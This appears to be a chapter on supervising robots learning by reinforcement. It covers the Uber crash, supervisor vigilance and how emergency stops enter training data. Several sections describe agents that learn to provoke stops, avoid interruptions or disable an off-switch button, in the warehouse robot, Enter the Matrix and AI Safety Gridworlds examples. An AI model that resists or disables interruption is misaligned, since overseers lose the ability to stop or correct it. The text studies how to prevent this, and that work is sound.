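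*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, reconstructs the seconds before the crash. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, pushing a bicycle across the road. It classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. An attentive driver would normally have had her in view from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a curve. Tests at the site showed that the car could brake from 71 kilometres per hour to a standstill in about two seconds. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and still avoid the crash.

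The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a video, and looked up about one second before impact. The car was then less than 20 metres from the pedestrian, roughly the distance it needed for braking alone, so she had no time left to react. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision.

By then, Uber had removed or weakened most of the other protections. The driving system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, to allow for a false alarm and let the operator take over. After that second it still did not brake, because it was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the crash, and it was too late for that. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid interference between radars. When a British research organisation repeated the scenario on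 a test track, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, who now also had to log events on a screen. The safeguard then depended on that one person's attention. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos.

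### Vigilance and over-trust

The NTSB regards the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring of an automated system, usually because the system seldom fails. It cites studies of simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation accidents, and its own investigation of a ship that ran aground. People detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make people worse at monitoring it. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

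The operator's attention lapsed even though the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. Visual Expert, a commercial website on human perception and accidents, refers to research in which fairly short sessions of monitoring an automated car reduced vigilance and slowed responses.

The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. The website Visual Expert disagrees about responsibility, arguing that passive monitoring inevitably impairs people, so they cannot be held to the standards of ordinary drivers. But the operator was streaming a video, which goes well beyond a lapse of attention and counts against excusing them altogether. On either view, if most people become poor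 monitors of a reliable machine, someone planning a training session will not solve the problem by replacing a careless supervisor with a conscientious one.

Unlike Uber's car, a robot in training fails constantly at first, which keeps the supervisor alert. Staying alert gets harder as the robot improves. In the earlier example, the risk of an accident fell from 5 per cent per episode to 0.1 per cent. If an episode lasts 30 seconds, the supervisor faces a potential accident every ten minutes on average at first, but less than once every eight hours by the end.

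The supervisor's judgement may also change. After watching a robot regain its balance fifty times, a person is likely to wait and see the next time it stumbles. That trust can be misplaced, since the Open Ant's performance sometimes collapsed without warning. But the vigilance studies involve drivers, pilots and plant operators, so they don't measure how large the effect is for someone watching a robot learn.

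After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a manager. A laboratory could easily copy these measures. A 20-minute run like the A1's needs no change of supervisor, but the D'Kitty's 20 hours of training would take at least five shifts under Uber's rule. Breaks alone would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the operator was distracted from early in the trip, a problem the chime addresses more directly.

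### How many dangers get through

Suppose a training run produces 400 dangerous events and the supervisor catches 95 per cent of them, missing 20. This is a good result if the worst that can happen is a fall onto foam, but a terrible one if each event could injure someone. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching all 400, the supervisor could miss no more than about one event in 40,000.

The average can also hide a decline in attention. Suppose 360 of the events occur early, when the supervisor catches 98 per cent, and 40 occur late, when the supervisor catches 70 per cent. The supervisor then misses about 7 early events and 12 late ones. The overall catch rate is still 95 per cent, but most of the misses come late, when the robot looks competent. An experimenter who measured the catch rate only in the first hour would greatly overestimate it for the last hour.

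Two supervisors in the same room tend to miss the same things, such as a movement hidden behind the robot's body, and each may rely on the other to watch. Adding a second supervisor therefore helps less than it would if their misses were unrelated. If both catch 95 per cent of events and their misses are unrelated, only one event in 400 is likely to escape them both. If the second person catches only half of what the first one misses, 10 in 400 escape.

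A supervisor can catch more dangers by pressing the button sooner and on weaker evidence, but this produces more needless stops. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues note in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (2023) that methods for safe robot learning often neglect the possibility that people give wrong safety signals. A person can fail to signal a real danger or signal one that isn't there.

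To see the trade-off, suppose the run also contains 40,000 moments that look slightly risky but are harmless. Two supervisors with different thresholds might then compare as follows:

| | Cautious about pressing | Quick to press |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 400 dangers caught | 95% | 99% |
| Dangers missed | 20 | 4 |
| Share of the 40,000 harmless moments stopped | 1% | 5% |
| Needless stops | 400 | 2,000 |

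If each stop and restart takes a minute, the quicker supervisor prevents 16 more harmful events but adds about 27 hours of interruptions. The extra time is well worth it if the events would injure people, but not if they would only scuff the robot's feet. The extra hours also tire the supervisor, and each needless stop may make a legged robot fall. Uber faced the same trade-off when it made its software wait one second before emergency braking, and it gave too much weight to false alarms.

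These calculations assume that pressing the button in time would have prevented the harm. Some dangers develop too fast for any human to stop. A glass that slips out of a gripper 1 metre above the floor lands in 0.45 seconds, before a supervisor with a reaction time of 0.7 seconds has touched the button. An arm moving at 1 metre per second that suddenly turns towards a shelf 10 centimetres away reaches it in 0.1 seconds. Other dangers, such as a crack growing inside a robot's leg, never become visible.

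The stopping distance determines which collisions a supervisor can still avert. With the figures above, a robot moving steadily at 1 metre per second has to be at least 95 centimetres from an obstacle when the danger becomes apparent. If 100 of the 400 events give too little warning, even a perfect supervisor can't prevent those 100. A supervisor who catches 95 per cent of the other 300 misses 15 more, so 115 events get through in total, although the catch rate measured only on avertible events is still 95 per cent.

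Slowing the robot down can let the supervisor prevent more of these events. If an arm suddenly turns towards a shelf 30 centimetres away, it will hit the shelf if it is moving at 1 metre per second, but the supervisor can stop it in time at 0.25 metres per second. However, some skills depend on speed. A robot that has practised only slow steps has not learned to balance at a trot, so the supervisor will still have to watch it make mistakes while learning to trot once the speed limit is removed.

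## What a stop teaches the agent

A stop that comes in time prevents harm, but it also enters the agent's training data and changes what the robot does later. The effect on the policy depends on how the learning software records the stop.

### What the software records

Off-policy agents such as the A1's keep a memory of past steps. Each entry holds the state, the action, the reward, the next state and a flag, d, which is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 if it continued. To learn, the agent draws entries from this memory and moves its value estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

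target = r + γ(1 − d)Q(s′, a′)

If d is 0, the target is the same as before. If d is 1, the second term is zero and only the last reward remains, so everything after the end is treated as worth zero.

When a person halts the robot, the programmer must choose what to put in this record. Setting d to 1 gives the future a value of zero, and the programmer can also subtract a penalty from the last reward. The programmer can instead leave d at 0, even though the episode is over, so that the target includes the agent's estimate of what it would have earned by carrying on. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues for using the estimate whenever an episode ends for a reason that is not part of the task.

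### Agents that provoke stops

A stop with a value of zero can attract or repel the agent, depending on what it expects from continuing. Many tasks subtract 1 point per step until the agent finishes, to make it hurry. Under this rule, an arm might be trying to push a peg into a hole with 50 steps left before the episode times out and little chance of success. Continuing is worth about −50 and a stop is worth 0, so the agent learns to provoke stops. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing is worth about −40, and the agent still prefers the stop.

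The supervisor stops the arm when it makes a dangerous movement, such as a lunge at a shelf. The agent can learn from its data that penalties end after a lunge, without any concept of a supervisor. If it lunges in every episode and the supervisor catches 95 per cent of lunges, the arm hits the shelf in one episode out of 20.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes termination bias, in which an agent may end the episode instead of completing the task if that is faster. *DERAIL* (2020) offers a simple test for it. The agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. Each step earns 1 point in one version and loses 1 point in the other, so a biased agent does well in one and badly in the other. Both papers deal with programs that learn by imitation,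 but ending an episode affects the total reward in the same way when a person does it.

If the rewards are positive, the incentive reverses. The A1 earns up to 1 point per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its future rewards are worth up to 100 points, and a stop recorded as zero removes all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), which models episodes that an outside party such as a human cuts short, argues that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned because an agent that survives longer collects more. This holds for the A1 but not for the arm with the peg.

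Researchers also use early endings deliberately. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to move, ends an episode when the torso or head touches the ground and gives no reward for the remaining time. This discourages falls and keeps the early training data from consisting mostly of characters struggling on the floor.

The table compares the possible records for two tasks with 50 steps left, ignoring discounting:

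| Record of the stop | Each step costs 1 (continuing is worth −50) | Each step earns 1 (continuing is worth +50) |
|---|---|---|
| Future worth zero | 0: provokes stops | 0: avoids stops |
| Future worth zero, penalty of 60 | −60: avoids stops | −60: avoids stops |
| Estimated future | −50: indifferent | +50: indifferent |
| Estimated future, penalty of 1 | −51: slightly avoids stops | +49: slightly avoids stops |

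A penalty on its own works only if it is larger than what the agent would lose by continuing. With a penalty of 10, the arm would score higher by provoking a stop. But too large a penalty discourages the agent from attempting the task. Suppose an attempt at the hole takes 20 steps and has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a stop. With a penalty of 60, the attempt is worth about 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × (−60) = −32, which is better than the −50 for doing nothing. With a penalty of 200, it is worth −74, and the agent does best to hold the arm still until time runs out.

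Rewarding the agent for every step instead of penalizing it removes its reason to end the episode early, but also its reason to finish the task. In one simulated test by Pardo and colleagues, an agent trained without discounting learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for staying alive.

Estimating the future avoids both problems and resembles the methods in the next section that learn as if no interruption had occurred. But the agent then learns little from the stop. If a supervisor always halts the A1 before the stairs, the robot's data contain no falls, and the estimate for the top step may be as high as for any other piece of floor. Adding a small penalty lets the agent learn from the stop without giving it a reason to seek one.

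### Stops for outside reasons

Supervisors also halt robots because the battery is low, a cable has tangled or the robot has reached the edge of the training area. Recording these stops as failures can teach the agent to avoid good behaviour.

Suppose an A1 walks perfectly, earns 1 point per step and reaches the edge of the mats after 100 steps. If the agent assumes no reward would follow the stop there, the walk is worth about 63 points after discounting. A gait that veers in a circle loses 0.3 points per step for turning but never reaches the edge, so it is worth 70, and the agent would learn to walk in circles. If the agent instead includes an estimate of the reward that would have followed the stop, the straight walk is worth up to 100 points and the agent would learn that gait.

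*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard off-policy practice to assign no future value after a true end but an estimated value after a time limit. This distinction can make a large difference. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and when they used an estimated value at the time limit, it learned to hop for at least a million.

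The edge does count as a failure if it is a staircase and the agent's sensors can detect it. The software cannot distinguish these cases by the button signal alone, so someone has to label the stop. The supervisor shouldn't have to label it before pressing the button, because they must be able to make an emergency stop without weighing the consequences. They can choose a reason during the reset, provided the software keeps the last step out of training until then.

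### Stops as a boundary

Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, model the emergency stop as a boundary around a set of allowed states, Ŝ. The supervisor halts the robot whenever it leaves the set. A robot crossing a cluttered room, for example, has no need to bump into the furniture or enter another room. The stops turn the original task into a smaller one with these transitions and rewards:

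p̂(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if s′ is allowed; all the remaining probability leads to a final state

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) if s′ is allowed, and 0 otherwise

After a stop, the agent remains in the final state and receives no reward for the rest of the episode. Because all rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1, this is the worst possible outcome, and the agent cannot gain by provoking a stop.

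The supervisor might rule out states that a good policy needs. To limit the damage from such mistakes, the paper compares the agent with an expert who already performs the task. Let H be the horizon, the number of steps in an episode, h(s) the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in an episode, and J the expected total reward per episode. Then

J(expert) − J(best policy under the stops) ≤ H × (sum of h(s) over all removed states)

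With a horizon of 100 and a summed probability of 0.02, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 100, because at most 2 per cent of the expert's episodes touch a removed state and each of those can lose at most 100 points. The true loss is often much smaller. For example, if the expert enters the forbidden region in one episode out of 500 and passes through ten removed states each time, the sum is still 0.02, but the loss is at most 0.2 points. If the expert never visits a removed state, the best policy under the stops does at least as well as the expert.

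This guarantee covers reward but doesn't ensure safety. In the model, the stop takes effect the moment the robot leaves the allowed set. A real robot travels some distance before it stops, so the supervisor has to draw the boundary at least that far from the stairs. The agent also has to cross the boundary to find out where it is.

In return, the agent has less to explore. Theorists measure the cost of learning as regret, the reward an agent loses by not behaving well from the start. For |S| states, |A| actions and T steps of training, one bound that Ainsworth and colleagues cite grows as

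√(H|S||A|T) + H²|S|²|A|

Halving the number of states reduces the first term to 71 per cent of its former size and the second to 25 per cent. The second term does not grow with training time, so it matters most early in training, when a real robot is at greatest risk.

A program can also learn where to place the stops by watching an expert. It counts how often each state appears in the expert's runs, then removes the least visited states until their combined probability reaches a chosen budget. It needs no record of the expert's actions, so videos could be enough. The formal guarantee is very weak. With 100 states and a horizon of 100, its formula requires about 95 million expert runs to be 95 per cent sure that errors in the counts add no more than 2 points to the loss bound. In one simulated test, however, the procedure worked with ten runs.

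All the experiments were simulated. In a game where a character slides around a frozen lake, the researchers put stops in the half of the states that the expert visited least. With these stops, two standard learning methods learned much faster and ended up performing only slightly worse than without them. Stops based on experts with flawed policies were also useful, but putting stops in too many states cut off the route to the goal.

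For two continuous-movement tasks, the researchers set simple upper and lower limits on each measured quantity. An agent balancing a pendulum had at first spun it as fast as possible, and a simulated cheetah had often flipped over and scooted along. The limits ruled out both behaviours, and over 48 repetitions the agents learned faster and more consistently. The A1 has a similar hand-written limit, which ends an episode when the body tilts by more than 30 degrees. However, the researchers derived their limits from policies already trained without stops. A real robot would first have to go through the dangerous training that the stops are supposed to make safer, unless the limits came from a simulator or human demonstrations.

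### A car that learned from its safety driver

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, tested learning from interventions on a real car. They modified a Renault Twizy, a 500-kilogram electric two-seater, so that an agent could drive it along 250 metres of private road. The agent received images from one camera and the car's speed and steering angle, and it chose a steering angle and a target speed. Its reward was forward speed. An episode ended if the car exceeded 10 kilometres per hour or if the safety driver intervened by using the brake, throttle or steering wheel, switching off the automation or pressing the emergency stop. The agent therefore received more reward the further the car got without an intervention.

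After each intervention, the driver took about 10 seconds to return the car to the centre of the lane. Meanwhile the agent updated its networks, which took about 25 seconds. The researchers had already tuned the learning method in a simulator, where they found that ending episodes conservatively produced a better policy. They also had to choose exploration noise with the driver in mind, because when the noise varied less, the driver could anticipate it more easily but the agent explored fewer actions.

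With random steering, the car needed 34 interventions to cover the road, and driving straight at a constant speed required 11. After 37 minutes and 35 episodes of training, an agent that learned directly from the camera images needed one intervention. A second version, which first compressed each image into a short list of numbers, drove the whole road without intervention after 15 minutes of training over 11 episodes that averaged about 18 metres each.

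This experiment showed that interventions can train a real vehicle quickly, but it gives little evidence of how reliable the vehicle became. The researchers reported each method's best performance on a single road. Even without that selection, zero interventions in 250 metres would be statistically compatible with a true rate of one every 83 metres.

The safety driver sometimes had to stop for reasons unrelated to the agent's driving, most often because someone else wanted to use the road. For these cases the researchers built an "undo" function, which discarded the episode and restored the agent to its state before the episode. Undoing an episode loses some good data, but it keeps these stops from counting as driving errors.

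Kendall and colleagues point out that the training signal weakens as the car improves. The random policy led to about 136 interventions per kilometre, compared with seven for the agent that learned from raw images. An agent might also avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain, because they are more likely to lead to interventions.

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) makes better use of rare interventions. A wheeled robot drove on pavements while a person followed with a remote control and took over when it hit an obstacle or strayed into the street or a driveway. From 17.4 kilometres of driving and 1,926 interventions, a neural network learned to predict the probability of an intervention after each command in a planned steering sequence. The robot then chose the sequence with the lowest predicted risk. Only about 5.5 per cent of the recorded points were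 interventions, so the researchers filled half of each training batch with examples that ended in one. The robot outperformed both an imitation learner and the method from *Learning to Drive in a Day*.

### Avoiding stops is not doing the task

Kahn and colleagues assume that a robot that learns to avoid interventions will also do what its operators want. This was plausible in their set-up because the agent controlled only the heading, so it couldn't avoid interventions by standing still. The Twizy's agent could choose its speed, but its reward was zero when the car stood still.

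Unless something pushes the robot to act, the safest policy may be to do nothing. Ainsworth and colleagues note that their allowed set includes the starting state, because the expert starts there, so a robot that never moves never triggers a stop. As future work, they suggest letting the set change over time, since the expert leaves the starting state after a few steps, or limiting how often the robot can visit each state.

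*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses interventions as the only reward signal. The agent receives −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. A policy that never causes an intervention therefore has a value of 0, the maximum. Postponing an intervention also raises a policy's value, because discounting shrinks later penalties.

People often find it easier to recognise a mistake than to correct it well, and the method takes advantage of this. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, an agent that copies the driver learns to brake hard, while an agent that avoids interventions can learn to stay out of that situation. The supervisor may steer for a few steps after intervening, but the agent does not have to imitate those corrections.

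Using RLIF with a human operator, a real robot arm learned to insert a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds of interaction, or about 20 minutes. On a second task, it unfolded a piece of cloth in 95 per cent of attempts after seven rounds.

In simulations, agents learned much better from well-timed interventions than from random ones. The simulated supervisor either intervened at random or usually intervened when its own action would have been clearly better than the agent's. On a two-legged walking task, with weak supervisors that scored about 20 per cent of the reference level, the agent reached 103 per cent with well-timed interventions and 19 per cent with random ones. On a task where a robot hand turned a pen, with supervisors at about 10 per cent, the agent reached 64 per cent and 28 per cent respectively. A supervisor who performs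 the task badly can therefore still train a good agent, but only by judging the agent's actions well.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied interventions that carry less information. They trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, while a program acting as supervisor stopped the craft if it descended too fast near the ground. Agents trained with RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground altogether.

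They explain this geometrically, using a simplified lander that spends its time hovering, landing gently or landing hard. The shares of time spent on these three behaviours add up to 1, so every possible policy is a point in a triangle with one pure behaviour at each corner. If the supervisor stops only hard landings, the stop rate is zero along the whole side between hovering and landing gently. An agent that only minimises stops has no reason to prefer one point on that side to another.

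In the full argument, each policy has a share for every combination of state and action, so the triangle becomes a many-sided shape with many dimensions. The policies with the fewest stops form one flat face of this shape. A supervisor who stops every departure from the best action shrinks that face to a single point, and avoiding stops then means doing the task. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, the face remains large and contains many useless policies.

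This can explain why RLIF succeeded with the peg but not with the spacecraft. If an operator intervenes whenever the arm strays from the hole, the agent has few ways to avoid interventions without inserting the peg. It has many more if a supervisor presses the button only to prevent harm. The more strictly people reserve the stop for danger, the less the agent can learn about the task from it.

### Staying close to a prior policy

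To choose among the policies that avoid stops, Pronovost and colleagues use a prior policy, one that the agent has already acquired, for example by imitating demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, gives the agent this score at each step:

−φ(s, a) − ωD(π, π₀)

Here φ(s, a) is the probability that the action leads to a stop, D measures how far the agent's policy π departs from the prior policy π₀ in that state, and the weight ω sets how much this departure matters. If ω is very small, the agent first avoids stops and then, among the policies that do so equally well, chooses the one closest to the prior. A lander whose prior policy descends clumsily will then descend more gently rather than hover, because hovering would be a larger departure. The best policy under this score provably never has a higher stop rate than the prior.

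The method was tested with stops that arrived late. A late stop misdirects the learning, because the agent is penalized for whatever the robot is doing when the stop arrives. If the A1 stumbles and the supervisor presses the button, but the robot recovers before it halts, the agent is penalized for the recovery.

Without delay, RLIF landed successfully in 62 per cent of attempts and RIFT in 99 per cent. RLIF's rate fell to 39 per cent with a delay of 16 steps and to 1 per cent with 32. RIFT's rate stayed at 99 per cent with delays of 16, 32 and 64 steps. The earlier example of a supervisor stopping a robot like the A1 also had a delay of 16 steps.

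RIFT also tolerated missed dangers and false alarms. It landed in 99 per cent of attempts even when the simulated supervisor missed 80 per cent of the moments that called for a stop. Its success rate fell to 92 per cent when false alarms would have interrupted 80 per cent of successful flights, and to 61 per cent when they would have interrupted 99 per cent. False alarms harm learning more than missed dangers because they end the episode, so the agent collects no data on what would have come next.

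The researchers ended episodes at a stop but kept the estimated future reward in the learning target, and one of their experiments shows why. They removed the penalty for stops and recorded each stop as an end with no future reward. The agent should have kept its prior policy, since nothing else affected its reward. But it learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Losing the future reward acted as a hidden penalty large enough to outweigh the prior.

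RIFT depends on what the prior policy contains. One prior, trained only on the penalty for stops, landed almost half the time, and RIFT barely improved it because the prior added no information about the task. In another test, the supervisor stopped the lander only for its horizontal movement, and some of the trained landers crashed into the ground, which neither the stops nor the prior had ruled out.

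All these results come from simulations in which an optimal policy or a fixed rule replaced the human supervisor. The delay was also constant within each test, whereas a person's reaction time varies and their attention lapses. An untrained agent has no useful prior policy, so engineers would first have to provide one through demonstrations or simulation. Training would also have to become much faster. The experiments used 2.5 million steps, which would take about 35 hours at the A1's 20 commands per second, roughly a hundred times as long as the A1 needed to learn to walk.

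## Whether the agent learns to avoid being stopped

The agent should change its policy after a stop for danger but not after a stop for a low battery. These aims conflict because the button sends the same signal in both cases. If the agent learns from every stop, it may give up good behaviour, but if it learns from none, it will keep doing dangerous things such as heading for a flight of stairs.

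An agent can learn to avoid stops by behaving so well that nobody needs to press the button. It can also learn to avoid them the wrong way, by keeping the supervisor from pressing the button or by making the button useless.

### A robot that learns to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns 1 point and sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort.

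The robot can learn to avoid being stopped without intending to resist or having any concept of a person or a button. It estimates the value of going outside as an average over many trips, and the interrupted trips lower that average. If one of its actions happened to disable the button, the same averaging would raise that action's value.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a Q-learning agent that earns points in one cell of a simulated grid. An operator who passes a red button sometimes presses it and steers the agent away. The agent can disable the button, and it can learn by trial and error that doing so earns it more points. The paper proposes continuing the interrupted episode in a virtual world, so that the agent never experiences the loss of points.

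### What "safely interruptible" means

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in its surroundings. Their description has three parts:

- The interruption rule, I(s), gives the degree to which state s calls for an interruption, from 0 to 1. It could be 1 when a supervisor has pressed the button or a sensor detects a cliff edge.
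- The interruption probability, θ_t, is the chance that an interruption the rule fully calls for takes effect at step t.
- The interruption policy, π_INT, determines what the robot does while interrupted, such as standing still or backing away.

The robot then chooses action a in state s with probability

θ_t I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) π(a | s)

where π is the agent's own policy. As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes, this formula makes any policy interruptible, but it may change what the agent learns.

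For a policy to be safely interruptible, the effect on learning has to disappear over time. Whatever the interruption rule and the interruption policy, there must be some schedule of θ_t rising towards 1 under which

V*(s_t) − V^π(s_t) → 0

V* is the best value achievable without interruptions, and s_t is the state the interrupted robot has reached. After many interruptions, the agent should therefore act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. An agent that instead earned as much as possible despite the interruptions would keep the warehouse robot indoors.

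### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of value estimates. They differ in how they value the next step:

Q-learning: target = r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: target = r + γ × Q(s′, a_next), where a_next is the action the robot carries out next

In an example adapted from the paper, the discount factor is 0.5. Indoors, the robot can sort boxes for 0.9 points or go out for 1 point. Outdoors, it can carry a box for 1 point or halt for 0, and either action takes it back indoors. Without interruptions, going out and carrying earns 1 point at every step, for a discounted total of 2.

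Suppose both agents have learned the correct values for this task. Going out is worth 2, sorting 1.9, carrying 2 and halting 1. The supervisor then starts interrupting half the trips, forcing the robot to halt outdoors. After an interrupted trip, the Q-learning target for going out is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because it uses the value of the best next action. The Sarsa target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because it uses the value of the action the robot took, which was halting. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, Sarsa's estimate falls to 1.95.

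| Method | Target, normal trip | Target, interrupted trip | Average | Choice, with sorting at 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 2 | 2 | Goes out |
| Sarsa | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Stays indoors |
| Modified Sarsa | 2 | 2 | 2 | Goes out |

Sarsa's estimate for going out drifts towards 1.75 and falls below the value of sorting, so the agent switches to staying indoors. Once the other estimates in the table have adjusted, sorting is worth 1.8 and going out 1.7, so the agent has no reason to switch back.

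Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa changes only how Sarsa computes its target. It draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as if nobody had interrupted, instead of using the action the robot carried out. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible under certain assumptions and that standard Sarsa is not.

The result holds only if the software records the action the robot actually took. If it recorded "carry" when the supervisor had forced a halt, the estimate for carrying would fall towards 1.5, and Q-learning would also keep the robot indoors. Recording actions this way could explain why a Q-learning agent learns to disable the button in *Enter the Matrix*.

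The interruption also has to consist of actions the agent could have chosen. A stop that commands the A1 into a standing pose meets this condition, but a relay that cuts the power does not, because no set of joint targets makes the legs go limp. For a power cut, the nearest equivalent is to end the record at the last normal step and include the estimated future reward.

### The assumptions and a few hours of training

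The proof assumes a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. A robot that can break its leg violates this assumption, because it can't return to the states in which the leg was whole. Like the classic convergence proof, this proof also requires the agent to keep exploring every action forever, and its guarantee holds only in the limit.

Interruptions make this exploration harder. If a supervisor always interrupts in a state, the agent never finds out what its other actions would do there. This is why θ_t has to stay below 1 during training. In one schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions, both the rate of random actions and the chance of ignoring an interruption shrink as 1/√n, where n counts the visits to a state. With four actions, and an interruption called for at every visit, the agent would try a given non-preferred action about twice in the first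 thousand visits and fewer than four times in a million. The A1's 20 minutes of training came to about 24,000 steps in total, and three hours would be about 216,000. A robot with twelve continuous joint angles also almost never returns to exactly the same state.

The schedule also makes the stop fail sometimes by design. Under another permitted schedule, θ_t = 1 − 1/log t, the A1 would still ignore about one interruption in ten after 20 minutes and one in twelve after three hours. The formula applies separately at each step, so during a one-second stop the robot would still carry out about two of the agent's commands. Engineers can choose a smaller chance of failure, but exploration then slows in proportion. The theorem can apply to routine interruptions but not to an emergency stop, which has to override everything else every time.

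The theorem requires interventions to become more certain as training progresses, but in practice researchers may reduce them. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that constant intervention may reduce exploration. In some of its experiments, the software disabled all further interventions once the robot had completed the task with fewer than ten in an episode. Disabling interventions is reasonable when they are meant to speed up learning, but not when they prevent injuries.

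The proof also covers only agents that store their values in tables, whereas robots use neural networks, which generalise to fill the gaps that interruptions leave in their experience, not always correctly. Many agents also add up the rewards from several real steps before estimating the rest. If an interruption falls within those steps, the lost reward lowers the target, and an off-policy method starts to behave partly like Sarsa.

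Some networks also carry a memory from step to step, which an interruption can disturb even after training has ended. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated drones that kept a memory of surrounding traffic. The drones had not learned to avoid interruptions, but their risk of a collision rose after another controller steered them for a while and handed control back. Three redesigned networks took the interruption into account, and the best reduced collisions after the handback by 74 per cent.

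### The off-switch test

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested these predictions on agents with small neural networks. The agent crosses a grid that represents a warehouse, losing 1 point per step and earning 50 at the goal. A tile in a narrow corridor has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent in place for the rest of the episode, which lasts up to 100 steps. The agent can disable this interruption by stepping on a button, but the detour adds four steps.

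The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent isn't interrupted, but an interrupted episode loses about 100. The direct route therefore averages about −29 points, while the detour reliably earns 38. The designers want an agent that ignores the interruption, but that agent scores about 67 points less per episode than one that takes the detour.

After a million training steps, A2C, an on-policy method, had learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy method based on Q-learning, had not. However, Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's software to record the executed action instead of the proposed one. They also switched off its usual summing of rewards over several steps.

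The test supported the theory at a small scale. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether an agent ignores interruptions depends on the quantity its method tries to maximise or estimate. Safe Sarsa, which they call virtual Sarsa, is an exception to the simpler rule the test suggested, that off-policy agents ignore interruptions and on-policy agents don't. It is on-policy but ignores them. In their version of the off-switch test, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while standard Sarsa and an evolution strategy disabled the interruption. An evolution strategy tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that earn more. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

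These results were less stable than expected from the proofs. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between pressing the button and leaving it alone, probably because the learning rate was fixed, whereas the proof requires it to shrink.

This reasoning suggests that an agent like the A1's would not learn to avoid stops either, provided the software records them correctly, because it uses its current policy to choose the next action when computing its learning target, as Safe Sarsa does. But the tests used small grids and ran for up to 100 million steps, which would take the A1 nearly two months.

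### The cost of ignoring stops

An agent that ignores stops also learns nothing from the justified ones. If a supervisor has always halted the A1 before the stairs, the robot may walk over the edge the first time it runs unsupervised.

Langlois and Everitt found a related problem in a second grid, where the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions were then random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because these algorithms estimate the value of the next step as if the agent would still be in control. Agents trained with standard Sarsa or the evolution strategy avoided it. A robot that ignores interruptions in this way could also ignore the effects of damaging its own motors.

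A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording them differently. For a stop, the software records the action the robot carried out. For damage, it records the action the agent proposed, so that the poor result counts against that action. The designer must therefore know in advance which changes to the robot's actions the agent should learn from.

Stops for danger, like those that Pronovost and colleagues studied, should instead carry a penalty for the agent. In simulated tasks, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that policies trained with a higher penalty per reset generally needed fewer resets. If the supervisor labels each stop during the reset, the software can penalise only the stops for danger.

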